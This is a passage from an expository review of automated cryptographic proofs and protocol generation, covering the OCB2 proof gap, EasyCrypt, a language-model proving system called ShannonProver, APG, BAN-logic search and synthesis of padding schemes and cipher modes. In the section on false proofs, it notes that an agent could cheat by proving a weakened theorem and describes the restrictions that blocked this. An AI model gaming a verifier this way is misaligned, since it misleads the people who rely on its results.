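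Inoue and Minematsu found the gap while rereading the proof for educational purposes. They believed OCB2 was secure and first tried to repair the proof. Within three weeks of their announcement, other researchers had shown how to recover whole messages. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) combines the results and notes that the attacks don't work on the other two versions, OCB1 and OCB3. The committee responsible for the standard, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), announced a "major weakness". The standard contained six schemes when Minematsu (2018) presented the attack in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*, but the edition ISO/IEC (2020) published two years later has five.

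Proof-checking software would probably have exposed this gap. A machine-checked proof would state the condition as a premise of the result about the masked cipher, and the software would reject any use of that result for OCB2 without a proof that OCB2 satisfies the condition.

### CryptoVerif, EasyCrypt and Squirrel

CryptoVerif, which Blanchet describes in *Mechanizing Game-Based Proofs of Security Protocols*, searches for the chain of games automatically and outputs it as the proof. *Automated Security Proofs with Sequences of Games*, by Blanchet and Pointcheval, presented the first automatic technique for proving both protocols and primitives secure in the computational model with explicit bounds. CryptoVerif has a fixed set of game transformations and a library of assumptions, so a proof that needs a new kind of reduction, or mathematics specific to one scheme, takes a lot of manual guidance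 or can't be done in the tool.

EasyCrypt is a proof assistant, a program that checks a proof as a person writes it. The user states a goal, such as that two games give the attacker the same chance of winning, and enters commands called tactics that break the goal into simpler ones. EasyCrypt rejects any tactic that doesn't apply. It can express almost any game-based argument, and experts have used it on several of the new US encryption and signature standards designed to resist quantum computers. But the user has to supply every step except routine ones, which EasyCrypt passes to automatic solvers.

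Squirrel is a proof assistant for protocols. Its users reason about messages and events much as they would in a symbolic model, and its rules guarantee that the conclusions hold in the computational model. Users do not have to write out each game and its probabilities, but they still direct the proof.

Other proof assistants can do this too. Lochbihler, Sefidgar and Bhatt (2017) used a framework called CryptHOL to prove both of the examples above: the security of ElGamal and the replacement of a random permutation by a random function.

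### ShannonProver

Since an EasyCrypt proof consists of many small steps that a program can check, a language model can try to write them. *ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, first published in July 2026) describes a system that does this. A cryptographer first writes the specification, which includes the protocol, the security game and the theorem to prove. The system then breaks the theorem into intermediate games and smaller statements called lemmas, and proves the lemmas.

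An agent called the decomposer handles the second phase. It chooses the games, writes the lemmas, and can leave placeholders for their proofs while it checks that the lemmas together imply the theorem. It then passes several lemmas at a time to a separate prover. If the prover fails, it returns the longest partial proof that EasyCrypt accepted and the goals that remain. The decomposer can then ask for another attempt, split the lemma, or change the chain of games. Ma and colleagues say that human experts also move back and forth like this, because a flaw in the plan often appears only when someone tries to prove its lemmas.

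The prover has to handle characteristic mistakes that agents make when they use EasyCrypt directly. In one run, an agent found the right lemma about a procedure call but first entered a tactic that replaced the call with the procedure's code. EasyCrypt accepted the valid tactic, but the lemma no longer applied, and the agent spent 35 minutes on a dead end. Another agent spent more than 25 minutes on a lemma it had chosen because the name looked relevant. A third proposed the right plan four times without carrying it out, because it couldn't work out the arguments the lemma needed.

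To prevent such mistakes, Ma and colleagues built a "proof-state compiler", an ordinary program that contains no language model. At each step, it lists the lemmas whose form matches the current goal. After the agent chooses one, the compiler fills in the arguments that the goal determines. It fills in a premise only if it exactly matches a current assumption. Otherwise, it leaves the premise as a new goal for the agent to prove. The missing condition in the OCB2 proof would become one of these goals.

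Agents also get stuck, so the system searches a tree of partial proofs. The orchestrator, another ordinary program, starts a second agent on a different branch when EasyCrypt keeps rejecting an agent's tactics, or when an agent undoes a major step and hasn't recovered within five minutes. It stops agents that stay far behind the others and gives new agents information about what has already failed at the point where they start.

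### What the experiments found

Ma and colleagues collected more than 1,600 lemmas from EasyCrypt projects and removed the human proofs. The lemmas cover schemes ranging from textbook examples such as ElGamal to the new post-quantum standards. For controlled comparisons, the team ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a sample of 40 lemmas.

EasyCrypt rejected a similar share of the agents' first attempts with and without the compiler, but agents with the compiler used a much smaller share of their budget on runs of rejected tactics. On lemmas that require an invariant (a property that stays true throughout a loop or a series of calls), agents with the compiler had more first attempts rejected. Ma and colleagues think the extra information led the agents to try stronger invariants.

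The tree search helped on the harder lemmas. A single agent that could backtrack proved all the lemmas that mostly involve stepping through a program, but it succeeded in 67% of runs on lemmas about invariants or changes between games. Allowing extra agents raised this to 90%, mostly because a second agent finished the proof after the first had stopped. The extra agents helped only after the first 15 minutes, by which time each version had found a proof in 82% of all runs.

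The first of three larger tests used ChaCha20-Poly1305, an authenticated encryption scheme that TLS uses. ShannonProver proved all the lemmas within a day, for $234 in model fees, when it was given the experts' lemmas. It finished the whole proof in 5 hours, for about $420, when it was given only the specification and the theorem and used the newer Claude Opus 5 as the decomposer. The decomposer reworked about a fifth of its lemmas after feedback from the prover. Ma and colleagues estimate that formal proofs like this one took experts weeks to months.

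MEE-CBC, a scheme that combines an authentication code with a block cipher, was quicker to prove. The system proved confidentiality, integrity and correctness in separate runs of 23 to 41 minutes, at most about two hours in total. It wrote and proved 33 helper lemmas along the way. An expert had needed a week for the integrity proof and another week to extend the security result to a more detailed model of the implementation. Both the expert and the system built on an existing proof about the underlying cipher mode. Experts familiar with the original project said the new part had required little human insight.

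The most difficult test was CMAC, a method for authenticating messages. Ordinary EasyCrypt users had spent three person-months on it, including time fixing small problems in the written proof. ShannonProver received the 333 original statements and proved 299, 60 of them by reusing its proof of a matching statement. Five kept their existing proofs, and the other 29, including the final security theorem, remained unproved. The proofs also rely on some results that remain unproved.

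CMAC may best indicate how the system would do on new work, because its human proofs have apparently never been public. The human proofs for the other two schemes come with EasyCrypt as examples, so the models may have seen them in training. Even for CMAC, people had already chosen the lemmas. The results therefore support the claim that agents can do most of the detailed work once a good plan exists, but are weaker evidence that they can plan an unfamiliar proof.

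The choice of model also matters a lot. With only a standard command-line interface, Claude Opus 5 completed the ChaCha20-Poly1305 proof in 8 hours, three hours more than with ShannonProver. Opus 4.8 failed in the same setting, without ShannonProver. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a proof into lemmas still depends strongly on the model's ability.

Two experts compared the agents' ChaCha20-Poly1305 proofs with the human ones without knowing the order in which they appeared. On lemmas about invariants and game changes, the agents' proofs were often less concise or less readable. For five lemmas, the experts preferred the agent's proof on every measure. One of these lemmas states that the encryption loop follows its specification. The human proof counted the remaining blocks and took 23 lines, while the agent's proof used the specification as the invariant and took 7.

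### Why a mistaken agent can't pass off a false proof

An agent in ShannonProver can only suggest tactics, and EasyCrypt checks whether each one is valid. When the proof is finished, the system writes it to a file and has EasyCrypt check it again from the beginning. It rejects the proof if any placeholder remains. A mistake by the agent, or a bug in the compiler or orchestrator, can waste time and money but can't make an invalid step valid, so nobody has to trust the model or follow its reasoning.

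An agent could still cheat by proving something easier, because a checker will accept a correct proof of a weakened theorem. In the experiments, the decomposer therefore could not change the theorem or the supplied definitions, or introduce extra assumptions. It could add new material only in a marked part of the file. People who use such a system on their own protocols need the same restrictions.

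The guarantee also depends on EasyCrypt being sound, meaning that it never accepts a false proof. A bug in EasyCrypt or in a solver it relies on could cause it to accept one.

The largest remaining risk lies in the specification, which a human wrote in all three case studies. For example, the usual security games for authenticated encryption test whether an attacker can read or forge messages under an honest user's key. They don't test whether a ciphertext can decrypt under two different keys, which is the weakness behind the Facebook attack. ChaCha20-Poly1305 has this weakness too, but a machine-checked proof of its security in the usual games is still correct.

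## How did earlier programs generate protocols, and what did they find?

In 2000, a program on a desktop computer took about a minute and a half to find the most efficient way for two parties with a shared key to authenticate each other. Later programs used guided search or worked backwards from the goals a protocol had to meet, and some of them produced longer protocols. Even so, designers kept writing new protocols by hand.

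### Trying every protocol in order of cost

APG, short for automatic protocol generation, is the program that returned Lowe's repaired protocol without its last encryption. The fullest account of it comes from Perrig and Song, in *On a First Step to the Automatic Generation of Security Protocols*. The user states the security goal, the keys that each party holds and the cost of each operation. APG then builds messages from a small grammar:

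```
message   = atom | encrypted | list
atom      = name | nonce | key
encrypted = (message, key)
list      = message, message, ...
```

Each message is a tree with names, nonces and keys at its leaves, and the number of possible trees grows very quickly with their depth. Alice has about 1,000 possible first messages with trees of up to four levels, and about 8 million with up to six. Three messages with 1,000 options each make a billion possible protocols, which would take more than a year to check at 20 per second.

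Perrig and Song therefore narrowed the search space by requiring that no message repeat a field or contain one of the parties' long-term keys, and that the first message include Alice's name. APG also ignores the order of fields, so {Na, A} and {A, Na} count as the same message. This saves a lot of work but can lose a correct protocol. If an attacker can pass off message 1 as message 2, swapping two fields might prevent it, but APG rejects the design instead. Perrig and Song don't claim that the most efficient protocol always meets these restrictions.

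APG sets a cost limit, generates every protocol up to that limit, sorts them by cost and checks the lowest-cost ones first. If none is correct, it raises the limit and starts again. The first protocol to pass is therefore the lowest-cost correct one in the restricted space.

The checker is Athena, which Song had published a year earlier. Like Tamarin, it searches backwards and can prove a protocol secure for any number of sessions, although it may run forever. In these experiments it finished on every candidate, checking about five protocols per second. Some of the searches would have taken hours at that speed, so APG first runs two crude attacks of its own.

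One is impersonation. An intruder who knows all the names and public keys, but no shared keys, tries to play Alice's part with Bob, and another tries to play Bob's part with Alice. Perrig and Song give an example of a design that fails, in which K is the key that Alice and Bob share:

1. A → B: Na, A
2. B → A: Nb, {Na, A, B}K
3. A → B: Na, Nb

Alice never has to use K, so anybody can take her place. The other attack is replay, in which an eavesdropper records a run and sends Alice's messages to Bob again later. This design fails it:

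1. A → B: A, {Na, A}K
2. B → A: {Na, Nb, A, B}K
3. A → B: Na, B

Bob creates a new nonce for each run, but Alice never has to return it, so her two messages from an old run also work in a new one.

### From requirements to output

Perrig and Song used APG to generate protocols for mutual authentication, once with a shared key and once with public keys. They defined authentication as injective agreement, the strongest level in Lowe's hierarchy. The table shows what happened to the generated designs.

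| | Shared key | Public keys |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost limit | 10 | 14 |
| Protocols generated | 19,856 | 46,518 |
| Open to impersonation | 12,098 | 46,378 |
| Open to simple replay | 18,770 | 40,687 |
| Left for Athena | 407 | 110 |
| Correct | 2 | 1 |

APG generated and pruned about 2,000 protocols per second, so this stage of the shared-key search took about 10 seconds. Athena then took 80 seconds to check the remaining 407 protocols. Without the two crude attacks used for pruning, Athena would have needed more than an hour for the shared-key search, and over two and a half hours instead of about 20 seconds for the public-key search.

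One of the two correct shared-key protocols is:

1. A → B: Na, A
2. B → A: {Na, Nb, A}K
3. A → B: Nb

The other has Bob's name in message 2 instead of Alice's. The name matters even though only Alice and Bob have K. If message 2 contained just the nonces, an attacker could open a second session with Alice, posing as Bob, and send her the Na from her first session. She would answer by encrypting Na and a new nonce under K, and the attacker could send this answer to her first session as if it came from Bob. Alice would then complete a run apparently with Bob, even if his computer was switched off. Either name prevents this because it shows which party opened the session.

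The comparable protocol in the ISO/IEC 9798 standard has the same first two messages, but its third is {Na, Nb}K. APG's version uses one fewer encryption and one fewer field, and Perrig and Song call it clearly simpler for the same purpose. But the standard protocol also keeps Nb secret, so APG's version can replace it only when authentication is the sole requirement.

Changing the costs changes the answer. Perrig and Song considered a smart card that encrypts quickly but has a slow connection to its reader. With a high price on sending data, APG returned:

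1. A → B: {Na, A}K
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}K
3. A → B: Nb

This has one more encryption and one fewer field. It also hides Alice's name, so Bob must know which key to try before he can find out who sent the message. That's no trouble for a card reader with one card in it, but a server with a million customers might have to try a million keys. The cost measure doesn't account for this.

Only about one protocol in 10,000 was correct with a shared key, and one in 46,518 with public keys. Perrig and Song also checked by hand the protocols that Athena had proved correct, and found no errors. The experiment was a harder test for Athena than the few human designs researchers usually used to test their checkers, because machine-made protocols can contain errors that no person would think of.

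### Three parties and a code generator

Many protocols need a server that gives Alice and Bob a new key. In *AGVI*, Song, Perrig and Phan (2001) estimated that a simple case has about 10^12 possible protocols. Their generator could produce and test 10,000 per second, so testing them all would have taken more than three years.

With extra pruning, the generator covered the whole space in a few hours. In that time it can examine only about 100 million protocols individually, or one in 10,000 of the total, so it must have ruled out the rest in groups. This is easier for secrecy than for authentication. If a message reveals the new key, the generator can discard every protocol that begins with that message without completing any of them. But whether Alice can trust Bob's reply depends on the whole exchange, so authentication is harder to judge from the first messages.

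The toolkit also produced different protocols for different goals. Key distribution has many possible requirements, such as each party knowing that the other has received the key, and an application may need only some of them. Song and colleagues report that some of the generated protocols were more efficient than published ones. Like APG, the toolkit didn't go beyond two parties and a server.

AGVI then translated the chosen protocol into Java. The translation was meant to enforce the proof's assumptions. For instance, APG assumes that Bob can always tell a nonce from a name, so the generated code labels each field with its type. The code also checks the format of incoming data and uses a secure random number generator for nonces. Whether the code was as secure as the design depended on whether someone had written the translation rules correctly.

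### Searching by score

Enumeration does not distinguish a protocol that nearly works from one that does nothing. John Clark and Jeremy Jacob, at the University of York, used BAN logic to give partial credit. BAN logic is a set of rules for working out what honest parties may believe after they receive a message. Burrows, Abadi and Needham published it in 1989, in the paper with the incorrect proof of the Needham–Schroeder protocol.

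One rule covers where a message came from:

*If P believes that only P and Q share the key K, and P receives {X}K, then P believes that Q once said X.*

Another covers when it was sent:

*If P believes that Q once said X, and also that X is fresh, then P concludes that Q still believes X.*

Another rule lets P adopt the belief if P trusts Q on the subject, as Alice might trust a server about Bob's public key.

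In BAN logic, parties send each other beliefs instead of data. For example, a server might send the statement "Kb is Bob's public key". Clark and Jacob used the logic as a programming language for protocols, in which a party can send only what it already believes. The logic's rules determine what the receiver may conclude from each message, so a run of the protocol is also a proof of what it achieves. Their first version, from 2000, supported only shared keys and used genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate the best designs found so far.

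Hao, Clark and Jacob (2004), in *A Search-based Approach to the Automated Design of Security Protocols*, added public keys. They write each message as a row of whole numbers for the sender, the receiver, the key and the beliefs to send. Suppose there are three parties, numbered 0 for Alice, 1 for Bob and 2 for the server, with nine keys between them, and Alice has five beliefs. The row

21, 8, 20, 7, 5, 34, 13

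then means the following. The remainder of 21 divided by 3 is 0, so Alice is the sender. The remainder of 8 is 2, so the server is the receiver. Dividing 20 by the nine keys leaves 2, the key that Alice shares with the server. Dividing the other four numbers by 5 leaves 2, 0, 4 and 3, which pick out Alice's beliefs, with 0 standing for an empty field. Almost any row of numbers is a message that somebody could send (the program skips a message if the key doesn't suit the two parties), and the search can move to a neighbouring protocol by changing one number.

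The score of a protocol with M messages is

w1·g1 + w2·g2 + … + wM·gM

where g1 is the number of goals achieved after the first message, g2 the number after the second, and so on. The weights w1 to wM determine how much credit the protocol gets for achieving goals early.

In one experiment, Alice and Bob had to learn each other's public keys from a server, and each had to know that the other had the right key for them. These are four goals. The program found this protocol, in which every sender signs with its own secret key:

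1. A → S: Na
2. S → A: Alice once said Na; Kb is Bob's key
3. B → S: Nb
4. S → B: Bob once said Nb; Ka is Alice's key
5. B → A: Nb
6. A → B: Bob once said Nb; Na; Kb is Bob's key
7. B → A: Alice once said Na; Ka is Alice's key

Alice learns Bob's key from message 2 and Bob learns hers from message 4. The last two messages achieve the other goals. The numbers of goals achieved after each message are therefore 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 13. If every weight is 500, the protocol scores 6,500.

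Hao and colleagues searched with simulated annealing. The program makes a random change and keeps it if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck on a mediocre design, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, often early in the run and less often as the run goes on. A run tries at most 400,000 changes.

When the weights rose from message to message, 18 of 20 runs found a protocol that met all four goals, compared with one of 20 when only the final message counted. Room for superfluous beliefs also helped. With three beliefs per message instead of four, the number of successful runs fell from 18 to 12. Some superfluous beliefs apparently became useful later in the search, and the researchers removed the rest by hand.

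The method generated longer protocols than enumeration did. Hao and colleagues report protocols of seven messages here and nine in earlier work, compared with three or four for APG. They also tried the method on a public library of 45 protocols, after working out the assumptions and goals of each from its published design. The program found a protocol for 38 of them, but many in the library are variants of one another, so the 38 represent 23 different specifications. The other seven needed features that BAN logic doesn't have.

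### Why BAN logic's approval isn't enough

That library includes both the flawed Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol and Lowe's repair. Hao and colleagues gave both the same assumptions and goals, so the specifications don't distinguish the flawed protocol from the repaired one. For both, the program returned the same four-message protocol, which resembles neither of them because the parties sign their messages before encrypting them.

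One reason is the assumption that Bob believes Nb is a secret between himself and Alice. In Lowe's attack that belief is false, because the attacker reads Nb, but BAN logic does not model an attacker who could make it false. The notation also hides Lowe's repair, which adds Bob's name to message 2. In BAN logic, message 2 can contain the statement "Nb is a secret shared by Alice and Bob", which includes Bob's name whether or not the real message does.

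López Pimentel and Monroy (2008) give the same diagnosis more generally in *Formal Support to Security Protocol Development*. BAN logic has no intruder and assumes all parties are honest, so it misses many kinds of flaw. It is also hard to turn a failed proof attempt into an attack trace that would show what to fix.

An unjustified assumption does more harm when a program searches for protocols, because the program uses every assumption that helps. The symmetric-key protocol of Needham and Schroeder fails because Bob can't tell an old session key from a new one. Deriving its stated goals in BAN logic requires assuming that Bob believes the key is fresh. Hao and colleagues included this assumption, and their program produced a protocol in which the server sends Bob the key with no nonce or timestamp. An attacker could replay that message just as in the original. When given the specification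 of the amended protocol, which omits the assumption, the program produced a protocol in which Bob first sends the server a nonce and the server includes it in its reply.

Hao and colleagues acknowledged that their results depended heavily on the logic they had chosen, and suggested passing the results to a checker that does include an attacker. Somebody would first have to turn the beliefs into concrete messages. "Alice once said Na" could become a nonce with a name beside it, a nonce encrypted under a particular key, or something else, and Lowe's attack depends on this kind of detail. The 38 successes therefore show that guided search can succeed in a very large space, but they are much weaker evidence that the resulting protocols are secure.

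### Working backwards from the goals

A protocol can also come out of a proof. Saïdi (2002), in *Toward Automatic Synthesis of Security Protocols*, started with the goals and broke them down until each remaining piece was a message that somebody could send. He used BAN logic with some extra rules. Here is how he derived a protocol for mutual authentication:

1. One goal is that Alice believes that Bob believes that they share the secret Nb. For that, Bob must first believe it himself and then tell Alice.
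2. Bob can create the shared secret by sending her a fresh nonce in a form that only she can read.
3. He knows Alice's public key, so he can send {Nb, B}pk(A). She acknowledges it with {Nb, A}pk(B).
4. The matching goal for Na gives {Na, A}pk(B) from Alice and {Na, B}pk(A) from Bob.
5. Putting the four messages in order and joining Bob's two into one leaves three.

The result is

1. A → B: {Na, A}pk(B)
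2. B → A: {Nb, Na, B}pk(A)
3. A → B: {Nb, A}pk(B)

This protocol contains Lowe's repair, since Bob's name is in message 2. The name is there because the rules put the sender's name in every message they produced, not because the derivation added it to stop an attack. Including the sender's name is good practice, which Needham and Schroeder didn't follow. A different rule for writing out messages could have reintroduced the flaw without BAN logic detecting it. The derivation also treats Alice's trust in the server about Bob's public key as if the server had already told her the key, so the protocol has no messages for fetching keys.

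Saïdi's prototype was an interactive prover in which the user chose the rules to apply. He described the method as correct, meaning that its protocols satisfy their specifications, but didn't try to show that it would find a protocol whenever one exists. He also acknowledged that people distrusted such logics, perhaps because researchers had found flaws in them. He objected that APG can return several protocols for the same goals, which he took as a sign that its language for goals is too weak. That seems unfair, because two different designs can both be right, and APG can use its cost measure to choose between them.

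Joshua Guttman's method, which accounts for the attacker, is based on two patterns that *Authentication Tests* defines for a new random value v. In an outgoing test, a party sends v in an encrypted form from which only an honest partner can extract it. In an incoming test, v comes back in an encrypted form that only an honest partner could have made. In both cases, if v comes back as expected, the partner must have acted after the test began.

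APG's shared-key protocol needs just one encryption because the same ciphertext, {Na, Nb, A}K, serves both tests. Alice sends Na unencrypted and gets it back encrypted under K, which is an incoming test of Bob. Bob sends Nb encrypted under K and gets it back unencrypted, which is an outgoing test of Alice. A designer who knew the tests could derive this protocol by hand and would know what each field was for.

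*Security Protocol Design via Authentication Tests* (2002) applied the method to a much larger problem than APG or the York programs attempted. SET was a standard for card payments over the internet, with phases for requesting a purchase, authorising the payment and collecting the money. Guttman designed a new protocol, ATSPECT, with similar functions and guarantees. But he did this by hand, using the tests only to decide how to combine nonces with encryption at each step.

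### Building a protocol from proved parts

The Protocol Derivation Assistant, from the Kestrel Institute and SRI International in California, also leaves the design to a person but keeps track of what has been proved along the way. Anlauff, Pavlovic and colleagues, in *Proving Authentication Properties in the Protocol Derivation Assistant*, show how to build a protocol for mutual authentication from a single small part:

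1. Begin with a general challenge and response, in which Alice sends a challenge and only Bob can give the right response.
2. Make it concrete. The challenge is a nonce, and the response is a hash of the nonce and both names that only Alice and Bob can compute.
3. Copy this with the roles exchanged, so that Bob can test Alice, and put the copy after the original.
4. Merge Bob's response with his own challenge, which brings four messages down to three.
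5. Add Bob's challenge to his hash, so that Alice knows that the challenge came from him.

With H for the hash, the result is

1. A → B: Na
2. B → A: Nb, H(B, A, Na, Nb)
3. A → B: H(A, B, Nb)

Each part comes with a theorem that the tool can reuse when it proves the next version. If the general challenge and response is secure under certain conditions, the hash version needs only a proof that the hash meets them. Using these theorems, an automatic prover took less than a second to confirm what Alice and Bob may each conclude at the end of the protocol. Proving the same things from scratch took about 20 seconds for Alice and 10 for Bob. These savings were small, but Anlauff and colleagues expected them to grow with the size of the protocol.

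Merging and rearranging messages can destroy a property that held before, so the old theorem doesn't always hold for the new protocol. In the last step, Bob's hash covers two nonces instead of one, and a person had to restate the theorem to allow for this. The prover also needed a hand-made ranking of the symbols in the theory. Without it, the prover failed to find the main proofs within ten minutes.

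Writing everything down for the prover exposed assumptions that the researchers had missed in their proofs on paper. For example, Alice must never send the response she expects from Bob, because then she couldn't tell his answer from a copy of her own. Breaking this rule allows the same attack as the one on APG's protocol without the names, seen from Alice's side. An automatic generator would need such conditions in its specification from the start.

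The assistant covered only authentication, with secrecy left for later work, but its rules could express important steps in deriving GDOI, a protocol for giving keys to groups, and MQV, which builds on Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Both were existing designs that people wanted to understand better.

### Why designers kept working by hand

None of these papers reports anybody deploying a protocol invented by a program. Perrig and Song say that some of APG's results were already in use, but only because people had found them first. Guttman, Herzog and colleagues write in *Programming Cryptographic Protocols* (2004) that new protocols at the time usually came from experts discussing them at length and programmers carefully coding one draft after another. Their example is the revision of the key exchange in IPsec, which protects internet traffic between networks.

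The number of possible protocols was part of the problem. If each message has about 1,000 possible forms, a protocol with four messages has 10^12 versions, which is roughly what Song and colleagues estimated. Adding a fifth message would lengthen a search from a few hours to several months, unless the pruning also improved. Faster computers help little against this growth. In the collections that López Pimentel and Monroy list, the model of SSH's connection set-up has six steps and that of TLS has eight. Guided search could generate protocols that long, but only with a logic that doesn't catch Lowe's attack.

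The programs also lacked some features that designers wanted. APG's grammar includes names, nonces, keys and encryption, but not the Diffie–Hellman exchange, which most modern protocols use for forward secrecy. The version of BAN logic that Hao and colleagues used doesn't include it either. Real protocols must also let the two sides agree on a version and a cipher, recover from errors and resume old sessions. Each of these adds branches to the protocol, but the early generators produced a single fixed sequence of messages.

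Saïdi expected devices on the web to be too varied for standards to cover, so that software would have to generate protocols for them on the fly. Instead, applications mostly adopted TLS and put their own messages inside it. Two strangers' devices can communicate only if both already support the same protocol, which favours a few standards that everybody has implemented. Several years of expert work is reasonable for a standard that billions of devices will use for decades, and saving one encryption operation matters less than it did on a smart card in 2000.

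Designers also had reason to distrust minimal protocols, since any change in the assumptions can make them insecure. Much of the advice from that period was to include more than the minimum. For instance, Gong and Syverson recommended in 1995 that every message include the identities of the sender and receiver, the name of the protocol and the number of the step, all encrypted. Most of this would be unnecessary by APG's criteria, but a protocol that included it would resist Lowe's attack.

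Meanwhile, checkers became good enough to change how people designed protocols by hand. A designer who can get an attack trace within seconds can fix the draft and try again, as the TLS 1.3 researchers later did. Some researchers automated the repairs. López Pimentel and Monroy count 26 flawed protocols among the 50 in one well-known library. With colleagues, they built Shrimp, a program that takes a flawed protocol and an attack on it, finds the faulty step and proposes a change, such as adding a missing name. A checker then tests the new version, and the process repeats until no attack remains. Shrimp repaired 90% of the flawed protocols in their tests. It had far fewer possibilities to search than APG because it started from a nearly correct human design.

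## Can encryption schemes be generated together with their proofs?

In the 2010s, programs began to generate encryption schemes together with proofs in the computational model, where the attacker can run any efficient program. Each scheme was a recipe for turning one message into one ciphertext, which is smaller than a protocol. Within a few narrow families of recipes, the programs produced thousands of schemes, including some already in everyday use.

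### Padding a message before encrypting it

RSA is a trapdoor permutation, a function f that anybody can compute with the public key but only the holder of the secret key can reverse. Applying f directly to a message is unsafe because the same message always gives the same result. An attacker who suspects that Alice sent "yes" can apply f to "yes" and compare the result with what she sent. Designers therefore use a step called padding, in which they mix the message m with a random value r, using hash functions such as G and H, before applying f.

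The best-known padding scheme, OAEP, sends

f( (G(r) ⊕ m) ‖ (r ⊕ H(G(r) ⊕ m)) )

where ‖ joins two strings. (Some fixed zeros, left out here, let the receiver detect tampering.) The security argument of 1994 had a gap that nobody noticed until 2001, and experts later spent about six months formalizing a proof for a computer to check. OAEP and its close relatives have about 200 variants in the literature, and there are between a million and a hundred million possible schemes of reasonable size, far too many for that kind of effort.

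Barthe, Crespo and colleagues (2013), in *Fully Automated Analysis of Padding-Based Encryption in the Computational Model*, presented ZooCrypt, a set of tools that searches automatically for a proof and for an attack. The proofs treat G and H as random functions that the attacker can only query, an idealisation known as the random oracle model. A simpler scheme than OAEP shows how such a proof goes:

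f(r) ‖ (G(r) ⊕ m)

1. Replace G(r) with a new random string g. The attacker can notice only if he asks for the value of G at r.
2. Replace g ⊕ m with g. Since g appears nowhere else, both are equally random. The message has now disappeared from the ciphertext, so the attacker can only guess.
3. Suppose the attacker does ask for G at r. He has seen only f(r) and a random string, so he has reversed f, which is hard by assumption.

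These steps are small changes to the security game, as in any computational proof, but here each one only rewrites the formula for the ciphertext. A program can check whether a rewriting rule applies and try another if it doesn't.

Without the hash, the scheme becomes f(r) ‖ (r ⊕ m), which is broken. To test whether the message is m0, an attacker XORs m0 with the second part, applies f to the result and compares the output with the first part. They match if the guess is right. Attack finding looks for tests like this, which anybody can compute and whose results differ for different messages. If neither the proof search nor attack finding succeeds, the scheme stays undecided.

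Barthe and colleagues ran the tools in batch mode to build a database of schemes, with attacks on the insecure ones and proofs with explicit bounds for the secure ones. A year earlier, *Synthesis of OWF-based Encryption Schemes* (Gagné, 2012) described a similar synthesiser that generated more than 100,000 candidates in a few hours. It proved close to 3,000 of them secure against chosen-plaintext attacks, in which the attacker can get messages of their choice encrypted.

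In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can also get other ciphertexts decrypted. The scheme with f(r) fails against this attack because the attacker can flip a bit in the second part of the ciphertext, ask for the decryption and flip the same bit back in the result. Gagné had no automatic way to build the chain of games for this case. He relied on a general criterion, that nobody can make a valid ciphertext without already knowing the message, and called it "unlikely to ever get general enough". ZooCrypt has proof rules for both kinds of attack.

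### Two halves that look random

ZooCrypt's success inspired Tiwari, Gascón and Dutertre, in *Program Synthesis Using Dual Interpretation*, to explore the same schemes with a general-purpose tool. Their security test is much simpler. It tracks whether each value looks random, and accepts a scheme if both halves of the input to f do. The tool found OAEP and some shorter schemes, among them

f( G(r) ‖ (G(r) ⊕ m) )

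Each half does look random, but the XOR of the two halves is the message. Take any trapdoor permutation g on strings half as long, and define

f(x ‖ y) = (x ⊕ y) ‖ g(x)

This f is also a trapdoor permutation, since nobody can recover x without reversing g. With this f, the first half of the ciphertext is m, so no proof can rely only on f being hard to reverse, though this isn't an attack on the scheme with RSA. The rewriting proof above correctly gets stuck after step 1, because the random string g appears twice and can't absorb the message.

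Generating a scheme "together with its proof" is therefore useful only if someone has proved that passing the test implies security. Tiwari and colleagues say that some of their schemes may need checking with another tool.

### A block-cipher mode as a labelled graph

To encrypt a message longer than one block, a block cipher needs a mode of operation. In the popular CBC mode, the sender draws a random block c0 and computes

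c1 = F(c0 ⊕ m1), c2 = F(c1 ⊕ m2), and so on

where F is the cipher under the secret key. The ciphertext is the whole list c0, c1, c2, …

Malozemoff, Katz and Green (2014), in *Automated Analysis and Synthesis of Block-Cipher Modes of Operation*, split a mode into two short programs. Init runs once and, in CBC, draws the random value c0. Block runs once per message block and passes one value on to the next run. Each program is a graph whose nodes are operations and whose arrows carry values. Every value must go to exactly one place, so using a value twice requires a copying node, dup.

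The security test looks for labels on the arrows. In a simplified version, a label consists of up to two permissions, "publish" (the value may go into the ciphertext) and "encrypt" (it may go into F). The rules are:

- A new random value has both permissions, and so does any output of F.
- A message block has neither, because the attacker may have chosen it.
- XORing a random value with a message block preserves the random value's permissions.
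- A dup node can give each permission to only one of the two copies.

These are the labels for CBC:

| Program | Value | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Init | random block c0 | publish, encrypt |
| Init | copy that goes into the ciphertext | publish |
| Init | copy passed to the first Block | encrypt |
| Block | value received ⊕ message block | encrypt |
| Block | output of F | publish, encrypt |
| Block | copy that goes into the ciphertext | publish |
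| Block | copy passed to the next Block | encrypt |

Every use has the permission it needs. Block also passes on a value with the same permission as the one it received, so the seven labels stay valid for every later block and cover messages of any length.

The rules about copies prevent unsafe reuse of values. If a mode published both r and r ⊕ m, anybody could XOR them to get m. If it put the same value into F twice, the outputs would be equal and the attacker would notice. But CBC can safely publish c0 and also use it to form an input to F, because the attacker can't predict F's output without the key. Two inputs to F can still match by chance, which limits how much data can safely be encrypted under one key.

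Now suppose Block sends m1 ⊕ r, then m2 ⊕ r, and so on with the same r. Block would have to publish one copy of r and pass on another that the next Block could also publish, which dup doesn't allow. The mode therefore has no labelling, and it is insecure because c1 ⊕ c2 = m1 ⊕ m2. ECB, which applies F to each message block directly, fails because the rules don't allow a message block as an input to F.

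An SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of constraints, can search for the labels. Malozemoff and colleagues proved by hand that every mode with a valid labelling is secure against chosen-plaintext attacks, then used a generator and the solver to find hundreds of secure modes. *Automated Security Proof for Symmetric Encryption Modes* (Gagné, Lafourcade and colleagues, 2009) had already used a logic with a few simple properties of this sort to verify CBC and other known modes. The advance in 2014 was to apply the test to computer-generated modes.

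### Making sure that somebody can decrypt

Like APG, the generator can leave out anything its requirements don't include, possibly even the message. For example, a mode that ignores the message and sends random bits passes the security test perfectly.

Malozemoff and colleagues therefore added a check that the receiver can recover the message. The check starts with what the receiver knows and adds whatever he can compute from it. In CBC he knows c0, c1 and the key, so he can reverse F on c1 to get c0 ⊕ m1, then XOR the result with c0 to get m1.

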